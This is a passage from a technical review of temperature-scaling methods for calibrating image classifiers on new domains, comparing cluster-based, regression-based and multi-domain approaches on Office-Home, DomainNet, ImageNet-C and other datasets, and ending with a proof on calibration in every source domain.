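The regression method keeps the clusters and their temperatures but replaces the last step. It fits a linear function from cluster means to cluster temperatures, then applies that function to the embedding of each new image:

$$(a, b) = \arg\min_{a,b} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(a^{\top}\mu_k + b - T_k\bigr)^2, \qquad T_{\text{reg}}(x) = a^{\top}\phi(x) + b.$$

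The nearest-cluster method can only return one of the $K$ fitted temperatures. A linear regression can return other values, so if the correct temperature rises steadily from one kind of image to the next, the regression can follow the trend beyond the source data. But it can also return a temperature near or below zero. A negative temperature would reverse the order of the logits and change the predicted class, so any implementation needs a positive lower limit on the temperature.

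The ensemble averages the logits after each of the other three methods has scaled them. Because all three start from the same logits, this amounts to a single temperature, the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{1}{T_{\text{ens}}(x)} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{T_0} + \frac{1}{T_{\text{near}}(x)} + \frac{1}{T_{\text{reg}}(x)}\right).$$

A harmonic mean limits the effect of one very high temperature but not of a very low one. If two methods give temperatures of 1.5 and the third gives 15, the ensemble uses 2.1. If the third gives 0.3 instead, the ensemble uses 0.64, which raises confidence even though the other two methods would have lowered it.

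### Results on 72 splits

Office-Home is a set of pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes. Its four domains are Art, Clipart, Product and Real (ordinary photographs). DomainNet is much larger, with 345 classes and six domains: Clipart, Infograph, Painting, Quickdraw, Real and Sketch. The classifier was ResNet18, an 18-layer image network.

In each Office-Home split, the network was trained on one domain, the calibrators were fitted on labelled images from two others, and the fourth domain was new. Four choices of new domain and three choices of training domain make 12 splits. DomainNet had 60 splits, from six choices of new domain and ten ways of dividing the other five between training and calibration. Because the network had not trained on the calibrators' source domains, even the pooled temperature was fitted on images from outside the network's training domain. This should favour the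 pooled temperature over one fitted on the training domain, which is the usual practice.

The ECE values below are averages over splits, and each split has one new domain, so no cancellation between domains can hide errors.

| | Office-Home ECE | Share of gap closed | DomainNet ECE | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled temperature | 6.80% | 0% | 7.83% | 0% |
| Nearest cluster | 6.98% | −6% | 6.44% | 24% |
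| Regression | 6.94% | −5% | 9.34% | −26% |
| Ensemble | 6.53% | 9% | 6.66% | 20% |
| Target-fitted temperature | 3.94% | 100% | 2.00% | 100% |

On Office-Home, fitting temperatures to clusters of images barely improved calibration. The nearest-cluster method beat the pooled temperature in only 4 of the 12 splits and was slightly worse on average. The ensemble beat all three of its members, but it improved on the pooled temperature by only 0.27 points, while a temperature fitted on the target domain would have improved on it by 2.86.

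The evidence for clusters is stronger on DomainNet, where the nearest-cluster method won 38 of the 60 splits and lowered average ECE by 1.39 points. The splits are not independent trials, since each new domain appears in ten of them with overlapping source data, but the gain is worthwhile for a method that takes so little compute. The method closed only a quarter of the gap.

The two datasets differ in too many ways to say why clusters helped on only one of them. DomainNet has more images, which makes each cluster's temperature more precise, and a wider range of styles, which leaves more for clusters to correct. The result may also depend on how k-means groups the embeddings. Gong and colleagues used eight or nine clusters, more than the number of source domains, so the clusters could not match the domains one to one. Classifiers are trained to separate kinds of objects, so some clusters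 may group furniture or animals across styles. Temperatures fitted to such clusters would correct for differences between kinds of objects, but the main problem in a new domain may be its style.

### The 8.86-point gain is over a different kind of method

The paper's abstract reports a decrease of 8.86 percentage points in ECE on Office-Home. The comparison is with earlier calibration methods for domain adaptation, which need unlabelled images from the new domain, and not with the pooled temperature. The closest of these earlier methods was TransCal. The pooled temperature was only 0.27 points behind the best cluster method, so it would have beaten TransCal by nearly as much.

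TransCal comes from Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*. It trains a logistic regression to tell source embeddings from target embeddings and converts the resulting probabilities into an estimate of the density ratio:

$$\hat{w}(x) = \frac{P(\text{target} \mid x)}{P(\text{source} \mid x)}.$$

Very large weights would let a few source images dominate the fit, so TransCal raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the largest ones most. It chooses $T$ and $\lambda$ together to minimise the weighted ECE on source images, with correction terms that reduce random variation. Pampari and Ermon use density ratios more directly, as weights in the loss that fits the calibrator.

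The results of this approach vary a good deal between tasks. For a network trained on Product and applied to Clipart, ECE was 42.1% without calibration, 32.9% with an ordinary temperature from the source domain and 40.4% with TransCal. Penso found that existing calibrators for domain adaptation consistently produced temperatures that were too low on Office-Home, and traced this to overestimates of target accuracy.

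The classifiers were different too. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, a deeper network, and trained it with CDAN, which uses unlabelled target images to make source and target embeddings alike. They observed that such training raises accuracy but worsens calibration, and their network had an ECE of 26.8% before calibration. The 8.86 points therefore reflect the choice of classifier as well as calibrator. The data also differed, since TransCal had unlabelled images from the new domain, while the cluster methods had labelled images from two additional domains.

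The abstract also gives the gain as 35 percentage points of improvement ratio. This measure starts from uncalibrated confidence instead of the pooled temperature:

$$\text{improvement ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{uncalibrated}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{method}}}{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{uncalibrated}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{target-fitted}}}.$$

A ratio of 100% means that the method matches a target-fitted temperature, and a negative ratio means that it is worse than no calibration. The ratio includes gains that a single temperature would have achieved anyway. In Wang and colleagues' own results for nine Office-Home tasks, for example, average ECE was 26.8% without calibration, 16.8% with a temperature fitted on the one source domain, 13.5% with TransCal and 6.2% with a target-fitted temperature. TransCal's improvement ratio is 65%, but the source temperature alone reaches 49%. TransCal closes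 31% of the gap between the source temperature and the target-fitted one.

### Photographs, drawings and the domains in between

Image domains range roughly in realism from simple drawings to photographs. Calibration error in the new domain is higher at both ends of this range than in the middle, which fits the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. A domain in the middle can have source domains on both sides, so a temperature fitted to both is a reasonable compromise for it. At either end, all source domains lie on the same side, so the temperature has to be extrapolated.

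*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) tests a DomainNet model that was trained only on photographs and can stop early to answer from an intermediate layer. The results below, obtained after calibration on photographs, show how much the correct temperature can change along the scale.

| Domain | Accuracy at the last exit | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Real (used for training) | 79% | 0.02 |
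| Clipart | 36% | 0.18 |
| Painting | 34% | 0.20 |
| Quickdraw | 23% | 0.23 |
| Infograph | 14% | 0.31 |

Calibration still lowered ECE on the unseen domains, but more calibration error remained on domains where the network was less accurate. A temperature that suits photographs is too low for images on which the network makes many more mistakes.

A temperature can also be too high. When Real was the new domain in Office-Home, average ECE was 4.92% without calibration and 7.47% with the pooled temperature. The network needed little correction on these photographs, and the pooled temperature probably lowered its confidence too far. Photographs seem to be the easiest of the four domains for a network trained on another one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on Art was 75.5% accurate on Real, 68.4% on Product and 49.4% on Clipart. One trained on Clipart was 70.4% accurate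 on Real, 70.1% on Product and 57.6% on Art. A temperature fitted on Clipart and Product, or on Art and Product, therefore corrects for more mistakes than the network makes on Real.

The pooled temperature was also worse than no calibration in cases other than Real. Over all splits, this happened in 3 of 12 on Office-Home and 9 of 60 on DomainNet. Someone deploying the model could not recognise these cases from source data alone, because the temperature is correct for the source data. In principle, clusters could help by giving photographs the temperature of the most photograph-like source images. But if all source images are less realistic than the new ones, even the nearest cluster may have too high a temperature.

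### Why regression on a few cluster means is fragile

The regression was meant for this situation, since it can extend a trend past the last source cluster. On DomainNet, it beat the pooled temperature in 30 of the 60 splits, but its average ECE was 1.51 points higher. Its margin in the splits where it did worse was therefore about three points larger, on average, than in the splits where it did better. In 11 splits it was worse than no calibration.

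Part of the trouble is that there are too few data points. ResNet18 embeddings have 512 dimensions, so the linear function has 513 coefficients, but there are only eight or nine cluster temperatures to fit. Infinitely many functions therefore fit every point exactly. They agree at the cluster means but disagree elsewhere, which is where new images lie. A common choice is the function with the smallest coefficients, but its predicted temperature depends only on the few directions in which the cluster means differ. If a new style changes the embedding in some other direction, the predicted temperature stays the same, even if the model has become badly calibrated.

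An exact fit also reproduces the random error in each cluster's temperature, and the resulting error grows with distance from the clusters. Suppose two cluster means lie one unit apart and the correct temperature is 1.5 at both, but the fitted values are 1.4 and 1.6. The regression line then rises by 0.2 per unit. An image five units beyond the higher-temperature cluster gets a temperature of 2.6, and one five units beyond the other cluster gets 0.4, which sharply raises its confidence. The nearest-cluster method would give these images 1.6 and 1.4, because it cannot follow a trend, whether real or false.

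The regression is also fitted on averages of many images but used to assign a temperature to each image. Single images vary much more than the averages, so even in a familiar domain, an unusual image can lie far from every average. Multi-domain temperature scaling, published a year later, fits its regression on individual images instead.

With more clusters, the regression would have more points to learn from, but each temperature would be fitted on fewer images and so be noisier. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, offer a way to ease this trade-off. They also run k-means on embeddings and fit a calibrator to each cluster, but they add a penalty for departing from a global calibrator, much as trial-based calibration does for speakers. The penalty keeps clusters with little data close to the global fit but lets those with strong evidence move away from it. They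 also calibrate each image with a weighted mixture of the clusters' calibrators, rather than only the nearest cluster's, so the calibration changes gradually between cluster centres.

The method matched or beat strong global calibrators in NLL and Brier score, with the most consistent gains on tabular data such as medical records. But the test data came from the same distribution as the calibration data, so these results do not show whether the penalty helps in a new domain. The penalty could only pull a cluster's temperature towards the pooled one, and the pooled temperature was the problem for Real in Office-Home.

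Lavi and colleagues also show that ECE with fixed bins can rank a cluster-based calibrator below a worse one, even when NLL and Brier score improve. The difference of 0.18 points between the nearest-cluster method and the pooled temperature on Office-Home therefore may not mean much. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) later retested both on Office-Home in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration* and found an even smaller difference, with 9.81% for the nearest cluster and 9.79% for the pooled temperature.

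## Multi-domain temperature scaling: a temperature predicted from image features

Clustering embeddings ignores which source domain each image came from. Yu and colleagues use this information, and they motivate their method with a demonstration on ImageNet-C. This collection contains ordinary photographs altered by 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Each kind of damage at each severity is one domain, and the undamaged photographs are the 76th.

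A single temperature looks excellent on the pooled images but much worse within individual domains. In the main experiment, with 31 source domains, the pooled temperature gives ResNet-50 an ECE of 1.09% when all source domains share bins, but an average per-domain ECE of 5.80%. The paper's charts show an easier version with only 41 domains. Yu and colleagues explain in the preprint that a single temperature does better with fewer domains, so the charts understate the problem.

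### The algorithm

Suppose there are $K$ source domains, and domain $k$ has $n_k$ labelled images $x_{i,k}$. Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$, which comes from the layer just before the logits. The method has four steps:

1. For each source domain, fit a temperature $T_k$ by minimising NLL on that domain's images alone.
2. Label the embedding of every image in domain $k$ with $T_k$.
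3. Fit a linear function from embeddings to temperatures by least squares:
$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\bigl(\theta^{\top}\phi(x_{i,k}) - T_k\bigr)^2.$$
4. For a new image, divide the logits by the predicted temperature:
$$\hat{T}(x) = \hat{\theta}^{\top}\phi(x).$$

The method needs to know which domain an image comes from only during fitting. It then predicts a new image's temperature from its embedding, whether or not the image comes from a source domain. For new images from each ImageNet-C source domain, the average predicted temperature was close to the temperature fitted to that domain alone.

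All images in a source domain have the same regression target, the domain's temperature $T_k$, although some are much harder than others. The regression therefore learns to tell the domains apart and can't learn which images within a domain deserve less confidence. With two source domains, least squares with a constant term finds the same direction in the embedding as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. When the embedding doesn't clearly identify the domain, the predicted temperature falls between the domains' temperatures. If the embedding carried no information about the domain, every image would get the same temperature, the average of the $T_k$.

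In the earlier example, domain A needs a temperature of 1.0, domain B needs 4.1, and a feature indicates the correct domain 80% of the time. The regression would predict 1.6 where the feature indicates A and 3.5 where it indicates B. Confidence would then be 77% in the first case and 64% in the second, while accuracy is 83% and 67%. Confidence is too low in both cases because an average of temperatures is pulled towards the high ones. Per-domain ECE is 9.0 points, compared with 13 for the pooled temperature and 8.3 for a calibrator that minimises NLL directly.

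The regression in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* was fitted to only eight or nine cluster means. Fitting on individual images gives thousands of examples, and the variation within each domain helps determine which directions in the embedding the regression should ignore. But there are still only $K$ different temperatures, so it remains difficult to handle a new domain that differs from the source domains in an unfamiliar direction.

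### Results on held-out domains

Yu and colleagues ran their main tests on three image datasets:

- **ImageNet-C.** The calibrators learned from severities 1 and 5 and the undamaged photographs. The new domains were the 45 combinations of damage with severities 2, 3 and 4.
- **RxRx1.** These are fluorescence microscope images of cells, and each experiment is a domain. There were 4 source domains and 14 new ones.
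- **GLDv2.** These are photographs of landmarks, divided among the clients of a federated learning system, in which many participants train one shared model. Each client is a domain, with 30 source domains and 14 new ones.

The networks had not trained on any of the source domains except the undamaged photographs. The table gives average per-domain ECE in the new domains.

| Dataset | Network | Uncalibrated | Pooled temperature | Predicted temperature |
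|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 6.87% | 5.70% | 4.55% |
| ImageNet-C | EfficientNet-B1 | 6.54% | 4.87% | 4.05% |
| ImageNet-C | BiT-M-R50 | 6.32% | 6.50% | 4.30% |
| ImageNet-C | ViT-Base | 4.09% | 4.01% | 3.86% |
| RxRx1 | ResNet-50 | 26.22% | 13.78% | 5.25% |
| RxRx1 | ResNeXt-50 | 20.71% | 11.80% | 5.07% |
| RxRx1 | DenseNet-121 | 24.49% | 13.08% | 5.38% |
| GLDv2 | ResNet-50 | 11.36% | 10.75% | 9.76% |
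| GLDv2 | BiT-M-R50 | 13.91% | 9.83% | 9.16% |
| GLDv2 | ViT-Small | 11.00% | 9.65% | 9.01% |

The predicted temperature had the lowest ECE in all ten rows. Compared with the pooled temperature, it cut ECE by about 60% on RxRx1, by 4% to 34% on ImageNet-C and by 7% to 9% on GLDv2. The paper gives no results for a temperature fitted on the target domain, so we don't know how much of the ECE gap between that and the pooled temperature the method closed.

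In each dataset, the method improved calibration in more than half of the new domains but did slightly worse than the pooled temperature in the rest, which the averages don't show. The large gains came in domains where the pooled temperature had an ECE above 8%. This is expected because, where the pooled temperature already works well, there is little room for improvement and errors in the predicted temperature can make calibration worse.

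The pooled temperature failed on RxRx1 for a different reason than on ImageNet-C. With ResNet-50, its ECE on the 14 new experiments was 13.51% when they were binned together and 13.78% when they were binned separately. Almost no errors cancelled, so confidence must have been off in the same direction in nearly every experiment, and it was probably too low. Without calibration, the network's pooled ECE was 33.57% on the source experiments and 26.18% on the new ones, so a temperature high enough for the source experiments would have lowered confidence too far on the new ones.

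Some of the gain on RxRx1 doesn't require any information about domains. With ResNet-50, the ECE was 13.78% for the single pooled temperature and 5.25% for the predicted temperature. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from raw confidence to accuracy, achieved more than half of that improvement, with an ECE of 8.99%. A single temperature is therefore a weak baseline on this dataset, although the predicted temperature's ECE was still 3.7 points lower than isotonic regression's. On ImageNet-C with the same network, isotonic regression had an ECE of 5.23%, between those of the pooled and predicted temperatures.

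The method improved calibration only slightly on text. On Amazon product reviews, with the language model DistilBERT, ECE in new domains was 7.77% with the pooled temperature and 7.59% with the predicted one.

### Predicting accuracy in a new domain

Small differences in these ECE values are hard to interpret because much of the remaining error may be noise. Each new domain in the ImageNet-C tests has 10,000 images, 50 from each of 200 classes. If their confidences were spread evenly over the 100 bins, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 3%. The GLDv2 domains may have as few as 300 images, and a perfectly calibrated network would then have an ECE of about 8% with 20 evenly filled bins. Real confidences bunch together, which lowers both figures. Still, a drop from 9.65% to 9.01% on GLDv2 could be a larger share of the true error than it appears.

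Yu and colleagues' second test does not use bins. If a model is calibrated in a domain, its average confidence there equals its accuracy, so the average confidence can serve as an estimate of accuracy without labels. They measured the average gap between this estimate and the actual accuracy over the new domains.

| Dataset and network | Gap with pooled temperature | Gap with predicted temperature |
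|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 3.96 points | 1.70 points |
| ImageNet-C, BiT-M-R50 | 5.23 points | 1.66 points |
| RxRx1, ResNet-50 | 13.66 points | 4.76 points |
| RxRx1, ResNeXt-50 | 12.88 points | 4.78 points |
| GLDv2, ResNet-50 | 9.40 points | 8.08 points |
| GLDv2, BiT-M-R50 | 7.34 points | 6.37 points |

On ImageNet-C, the predicted temperature cut this gap by 57% for ResNet-50 and 68% for BiT-M-R50, but cut ECE by only 20% and 34%. With 10,000 images per domain, the standard error of the accuracy is at most half a point, so the gap is the clearer evidence that the method works on ImageNet-C. The gap is also a more lenient measure than ECE, since overconfidence on some images can offset underconfidence on others in the same domain. On GLDv2, the gap stayed above six points, so noisy bins don't fully explain the small gains there.

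(One pair of published figures doesn't fit together. A domain's ECE can never be smaller than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, yet for ResNeXt-50 with the pooled temperature the average ECE is 11.80% and the average gap 12.88 points. The two may come from different runs.)

### Do more flexible regressions help?

More flexible functions brought little improvement. On RxRx1 with ResNet-50, kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves, had an ECE of 4.99%, compared with 5.25% for ordinary least squares. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, had 5.26%, and a regression less sensitive to outliers had 5.29%. A two-layer neural network did worse, at 5.62%. There were only four different temperatures to learn from, so there was little curvature to fit. Thermometer, a later method for language tasks, uses a non-linear function and learns from a different kind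 of domain.

Nearest-neighbour regression had an ECE of 5.44%, within 0.2 points of the linear function. It averages the temperatures of the most similar source images, so it can't predict a temperature outside the range of the four source temperatures. Its similar ECE therefore suggests that the large gain on RxRx1 came almost entirely from choosing well within that range, rather than from extrapolating beyond it.

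Least squares also takes little compute. On ImageNet-C, the whole fit took 50 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for the pooled temperature, and each new image requires only one extra weighted sum.

### How new the new domains were

The main ImageNet-C test was fairly easy because the calibrator was fitted on both milder and stronger forms of every kind of damage it was tested on. The new domains lie between the source domains in severity, though this is not strictly interpolation, since a photograph with medium blur is not a mixture of lightly and heavily blurred photographs.

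A harder test in the appendix used the undamaged photographs and severities 1 to 4 as source domains, and treated severity 5 as unseen. All figures are again per-domain ECE.

| Network | Uncalibrated | Pooled temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.45% | 7.97% | 5.89% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.37% | 10.45% | 8.31% |
| BiT-M-R50 | 9.05% | 11.01% | 7.71% |
| ViT-Base | 7.02% | 7.33% | 6.16% |

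For every network, the predicted temperature beat the pooled one by a wider margin than in the main test. For ViT-Base, for example, the gain was 1.17 points instead of 0.15. The pooled temperature suits mild damage and does badly at severity 5, so there was more to gain. But ECE was also higher than in the main test, and for EfficientNet-B1 both calibrators did worse than no calibration.

Yu and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet-B1 was an exception because its training, which included adversarial and altered images, helps it withstand severe damage. Their results also fit another explanation. Without calibration, the network's ECE in the main test's source domains, mostly severities 1 and 5, was 6.78% when computed per domain but 2.88% when the domains shared bins, so the errors in different domains had opposite signs. The network may have been underconfident on mild damage and overconfident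 on severe damage. A temperature fitted mainly on mild damage would then be below 1 and would raise confidence at severity 5, where it was already too high.

*Beyond Overconfidence* tested three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found all three underconfident on undamaged photographs. Damage raises confidence relative to accuracy in both old and new networks, so the correct temperature tends to rise with severity, but from a different starting point. For EVA, a temperature fitted on undamaged photographs increased ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 at severity 5. The relation between damage and temperature therefore has to be learned separately for each network.

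Testing on an unfamiliar kind of damage would be more demanding than testing on a higher severity. Yu and colleagues mention dividing ImageNet-C by kind of damage, but they only report results for dividing it by severity. For RxRx1, they tried three more random choices of the four source experiments. They plot the ECE of each experiment but don't report averages for these choices.

### What a straight line does outside the source domains

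A toy case shows the risk of extrapolation. Suppose that the embedding reveals the severity $s$ of the damage and that the correct temperature is

$$T = 1.0 + 0.2\,s.$$

A calibrator fitted on severities 1 and 5, where the temperatures are 1.2 and 2.0, recovers this line. It predicts 1.6 at severity 3, which is correct, and 2.8 at severity 9, which is correct only if the trend continues unchanged. At $s = -5$ it predicts a temperature of zero, and the logits can't be divided by zero. Damage can't have a negative severity, but the embedding of a new image can differ from those of undamaged photographs in the opposite direction to damage, for instance because the object is unusually clear.

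Yu and colleagues describe the predicted temperature as a positive number, but their formula doesn't ensure that it is. Small positive temperatures are also a problem. At a temperature of 0.1, a logit margin of 2 gives a confidence of practically 1. A simple remedy is to set a minimum temperature, such as 0.5. Another is to fit the line to the logarithm of the temperature, so that the prediction is always positive.

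| Severity | −5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to $T$ | 0 | 1.2 | 1.60 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Line fitted to $\log T$ | 0.56 | 1.2 | 1.55 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The two versions almost agree between the source domains and diverge outside them. Data from severities 1 and 5 aren't enough to tell which is right at severity 9. The floor matters more for underconfident networks, because their temperatures start closer to zero. For example, the line $0.7 + 0.2\,s$ reaches zero at $s = -3.5$.

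### A bound on the error in a new domain

Yu and colleagues also prove a bound, adapted from earlier theory on learning across domains. Let $h(x)$ be the confidence that a calibrator gives for input $x$, and let $h^{*}_k$ be the best calibrator for domain $k$, meaning the one with the lowest ECE there. The error of $h$ in domain $k$ is its average distance from that best calibrator:

$$\varepsilon_k(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_k}\bigl|h^{*}_k(x) - h(x)\bigr|.$$

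Let $P^{\alpha}$ be a mixture of the source domains' inputs with weights $\alpha_k$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number chosen in advance,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat{\alpha}_k\,\hat{\varepsilon}_k(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\bar{\mathcal{H}}}\bigl(P^{\hat{\alpha}}, P_{\text{new}}\bigr) \;+\; \lambda \;+\; \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Pdim}(\mathcal{H})}{\sqrt{nK}}\right).$$

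The terms on the right are as follows:

- **Source error.** This is a weighted average of the errors $\hat{\varepsilon}_k(h)$ measured on the source data. The best calibrator for a source domain is never known exactly, but that domain's own fitted temperature can stand in for it. The weights $\hat{\alpha}_k$ depend on the new domain, though the average can't exceed the error in the worst source domain.
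- **Divergence.** This measures how easily one can tell inputs in the new domain from inputs in the mixture:
$$d_{\bar{\mathcal{H}}}(P,P') = 2\sup_{A}\,\bigl|P(A)-P'(A)\bigr|.$$
Each set $A$ contains the inputs on which some two calibrators in the class $\mathcal{H}$ differ by more than some threshold. (The paper omits the 2, but the factor of ½ in the bound is valid only with it.) Estimating the divergence requires unlabelled inputs from the new domain.
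- **Best joint error, $\lambda$.** This is the lowest total error that any one calibrator in $\mathcal{H}$ could have on the mixture and the new domain together. It is large if similar inputs need different confidence in the two. Measuring it requires labels from the new domain.
- **Sampling error.** This shrinks with the number $n$ of images per source domain and grows with the pseudo-dimension $\mathrm{Pdim}(\mathcal{H})$, a measure of how flexible the calibrators are. It depends only on the source data and the class of calibrators, but the notation $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

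The proof compares $h$ with the calibrator that has the lowest joint error. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $h$ to the new domain's best calibrator is at most the distance from $h$ to this joint calibrator plus the distance from the joint calibrator to the new domain's best. The divergence accounts for measuring the first of these distances on the mixture instead of in the new domain. A second use of the triangle inequality replaces the joint calibrator with the mixture's best, and the sampling error accounts for the finite data.

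The weights $\hat{\alpha}_k$ minimise the sum of the divergence term and $\lambda$, so that sum is never larger than it would be for the pooled data or any single source domain. Yu and colleagues argue that a single temperature has a larger source error and so a larger bound. This is a reason to seek good calibration in every source domain, but a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error.

We also can't check in advance that the bound is small, because the divergence and $\lambda$ both depend on the new domain. If the sets $A$ separate the new domain perfectly from the mixture, the divergence term alone equals 1, and the bound is uninformative because confidence can't be off by more than 1. The method needs embeddings that distinguish the source domains from one another, but the bound is useful only if the new domain is hard to distinguish from their mixture.

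### A retest on four other datasets

The gains largely disappeared when Choi and colleagues retested the method. They used four datasets with four domains each: PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), Office-Home, VLCS (photographs from four collections) and Digits-DG (four styles of digits). They treated each domain in turn as new and used the other three as sources. The network was ResNet-18, and the ECE values are averages over the four new domains and five runs.

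| Dataset | Pooled temperature | Predicted temperature | Target-fitted temperature | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9.06% | 9.50% | 3.60% | −8% |
| Office-Home | 9.79% | 10.30% | 3.05% | −8% |
| VLCS | 14.00% | 13.08% | 8.69% | 17% |
| Digits-DG | 11.08% | 10.85% | 4.74% | 4% |

The 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap on every dataset except VLCS. Most of the gain on VLCS came from one domain, Caltech, where the predicted temperature mostly undid harm from the pooled one. ECE on Caltech was 2.31% without calibration, 5.38% with the pooled temperature and 2.78% with the predicted temperature.

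One likely reason for the weak results is that the network had trained on the same three domains that the calibrator used. Temperatures fitted on held-out images from those domains show how overconfident the network is on familiar kinds of images, and may contain little information about unfamiliar ones. On PACS, with sketches as the new domain, ECE was 14.21% with the pooled temperature, 15.18% with the predicted one and 4.07% with one fitted on sketches. In the RxRx1 and GLDv2 experiments, the network had not trained on the source domains, so their temperatures reflected its calibration on unfamiliar data. The small number of source domains is a less convincing explanation, since the largest gains came on RxRx1, which had only four.

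Reserving some domains for the calibrator could address this, but it leaves fewer for training the network. When Choi and colleagues trained the network on one PACS domain instead of three, to leave two for calibration, its accuracy in the new domain fell from 78% to 50%. Better calibration would hardly make up for such a loss, so the method suits cases where labelled domains remain after the network has all the training data it needs.

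Results from related methods also suggest caution in setting confidence from embeddings. Density-aware calibration adjusts each image's temperature by how far its embeddings lie from familiar ones, without needing several domains. Roschewitz and colleagues included it in their comparison and found that calibrators designed for shifted data were not necessarily much better than simpler ones. For text classification, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports that a calibrator trained on unaltered embeddings overfitted its training datasets and did poorly on unseen ones. Shuffling the embedding's coordinates during training reduced the problem, but calibration was still slightly worse than without embeddings.

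## Requiring calibration in every source domain at once

Multi-domain temperature scaling corrects for the fact that the same logits can mean different things in different domains. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, treat such a difference as a sign that something is wrong with the model. Suppose a classifier gives many patients a 90% chance of illness, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital but 95% in another. The features that led to the 90% are related to illness differently in the two hospitals, and may be related to it differently again in a third. Wald and colleagues therefore look for a classifier that is calibrated in every source domain at once.

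### Calibration and invariance

Let $Y$ be 1 or 0, let $f(X)$ be the predicted probability that $Y=1$, and let $E$ be the domain. The classifier is calibrated on the source domains $e_1,\dots,e_k$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=p,\ E=e_i] = p$$

for every domain $e_i$ and every value $p$ that $f$ gives there. A weaker property, invariance, requires only that a given score go with the same rate of positives in every domain, whether or not that rate equals $p$:

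$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=p,\ E=e_i] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=p,\ E=e_j].$$

A classifier that is calibrated in every source domain is also invariant. Conversely, applying a single function to an invariant classifier's scores calibrates it in all of these domains. The function replaces each score with the rate of positives among examples with that score, and it never raises the squared error in any domain.

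If the model is invariant, a sufficiently flexible calibrator fitted on pooled data will calibrate it in every source domain, and knowing which domain each input came from doesn't help. The model in the example of A and B is not invariant, so no function of its score can be calibrated in every source domain.

A classifier that always answers 50% can be calibrated in every domain without being useful, like a forecaster who gives the yearly frequency of rain as the forecast every day. Any method based on calibration therefore also has to reward accuracy.

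### A colour that predicts the label

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), with some labels deliberately wrong. In the standard version, the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour does so 90% of the time in one source domain, 80% in the other and only 10% in the new domain.

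Suppose shape and colour are two yes-or-no clues whose errors are independent. The best classifier for the pooled source data follows the colour whenever the clues disagree. The table shows the confidence and accuracy of this classifier and of one that uses only shape.

| | Confidence | Accuracy, source 1 | Accuracy, source 2 | Accuracy, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clues, when they agree | 0.94 | 96% | 92% | 25% |
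| Both clues, when they disagree | 0.65 | 75% | 57% | 4% |
| Shape only | 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The classifier that uses both clues is perfectly calibrated and 85% accurate on the pooled source data. In the new domain, its average confidence is 74% but its accuracy is 10%. The only sign of this problem in the source data is that its confidence is off by up to ten percentage points within each domain. Only the classifier that uses shape alone and the one that always outputs 50% are calibrated in both source domains.

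An ordinary calibrator can't turn the first classifier into the shape-only one. The first classifier's four scores, from the highest predicted chance of a high digit to the lowest, belong to images where both clues indicate a high digit, only the colour does, only the shape does, and neither does. A calibrator that preserves this order can merge neighbouring scores, but it can't merge the first with the third, as the shape-only classifier does, without also merging the second. The only order-preserving calibrator that is right in both source domains gives 50% to every image, so removing the influence of colour without losing the shape requires changing the model.

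### How many domains are enough

Wald and colleagues prove that calibration in enough source domains eliminates misleading features, in a setting where all features follow normal distributions and the classifier is linear. The label is 1 with the same probability $\eta$ in every domain. Given the label, the stable features have the same distribution everywhere, while the $d$ spurious features have their own mean and covariance in each domain $i$:

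$$X_{\text{stable}} \mid Y=y \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl((y-\tfrac12)\mu,\ \Sigma\bigr), \qquad X_{\text{spurious}} \mid Y=y \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl((y-\tfrac12)\mu_i,\ \Sigma_i\bigr).$$

The two groups of features are independent given the label. The classifier applies an invertible function, such as the sigmoid, to a score $s = w^{\top}x + b$. If it is calibrated in $k > 2d$ source domains in general position, its weights on all spurious features are zero, and it is also calibrated in every other domain of this kind.

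General position means that for every non-zero vector $v$ with $d$ entries, the vectors $(\Sigma_i v + \mu_i,\ 1)$ for the $k$ domains span all $d+1$ dimensions. This condition rules out coincidences between domains. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy the condition with probability 1.

The proof goes as follows:

1. Given the label, the score in domain $i$ is normal. Write $m_i$ for the difference between its means for the two labels and $v_i$ for its variance.
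2. The log odds that $Y=1$ are then a straight line in the score:
$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid s)}{P(Y=0 \mid s)} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \frac{m_i}{v_i}(s-b).$$
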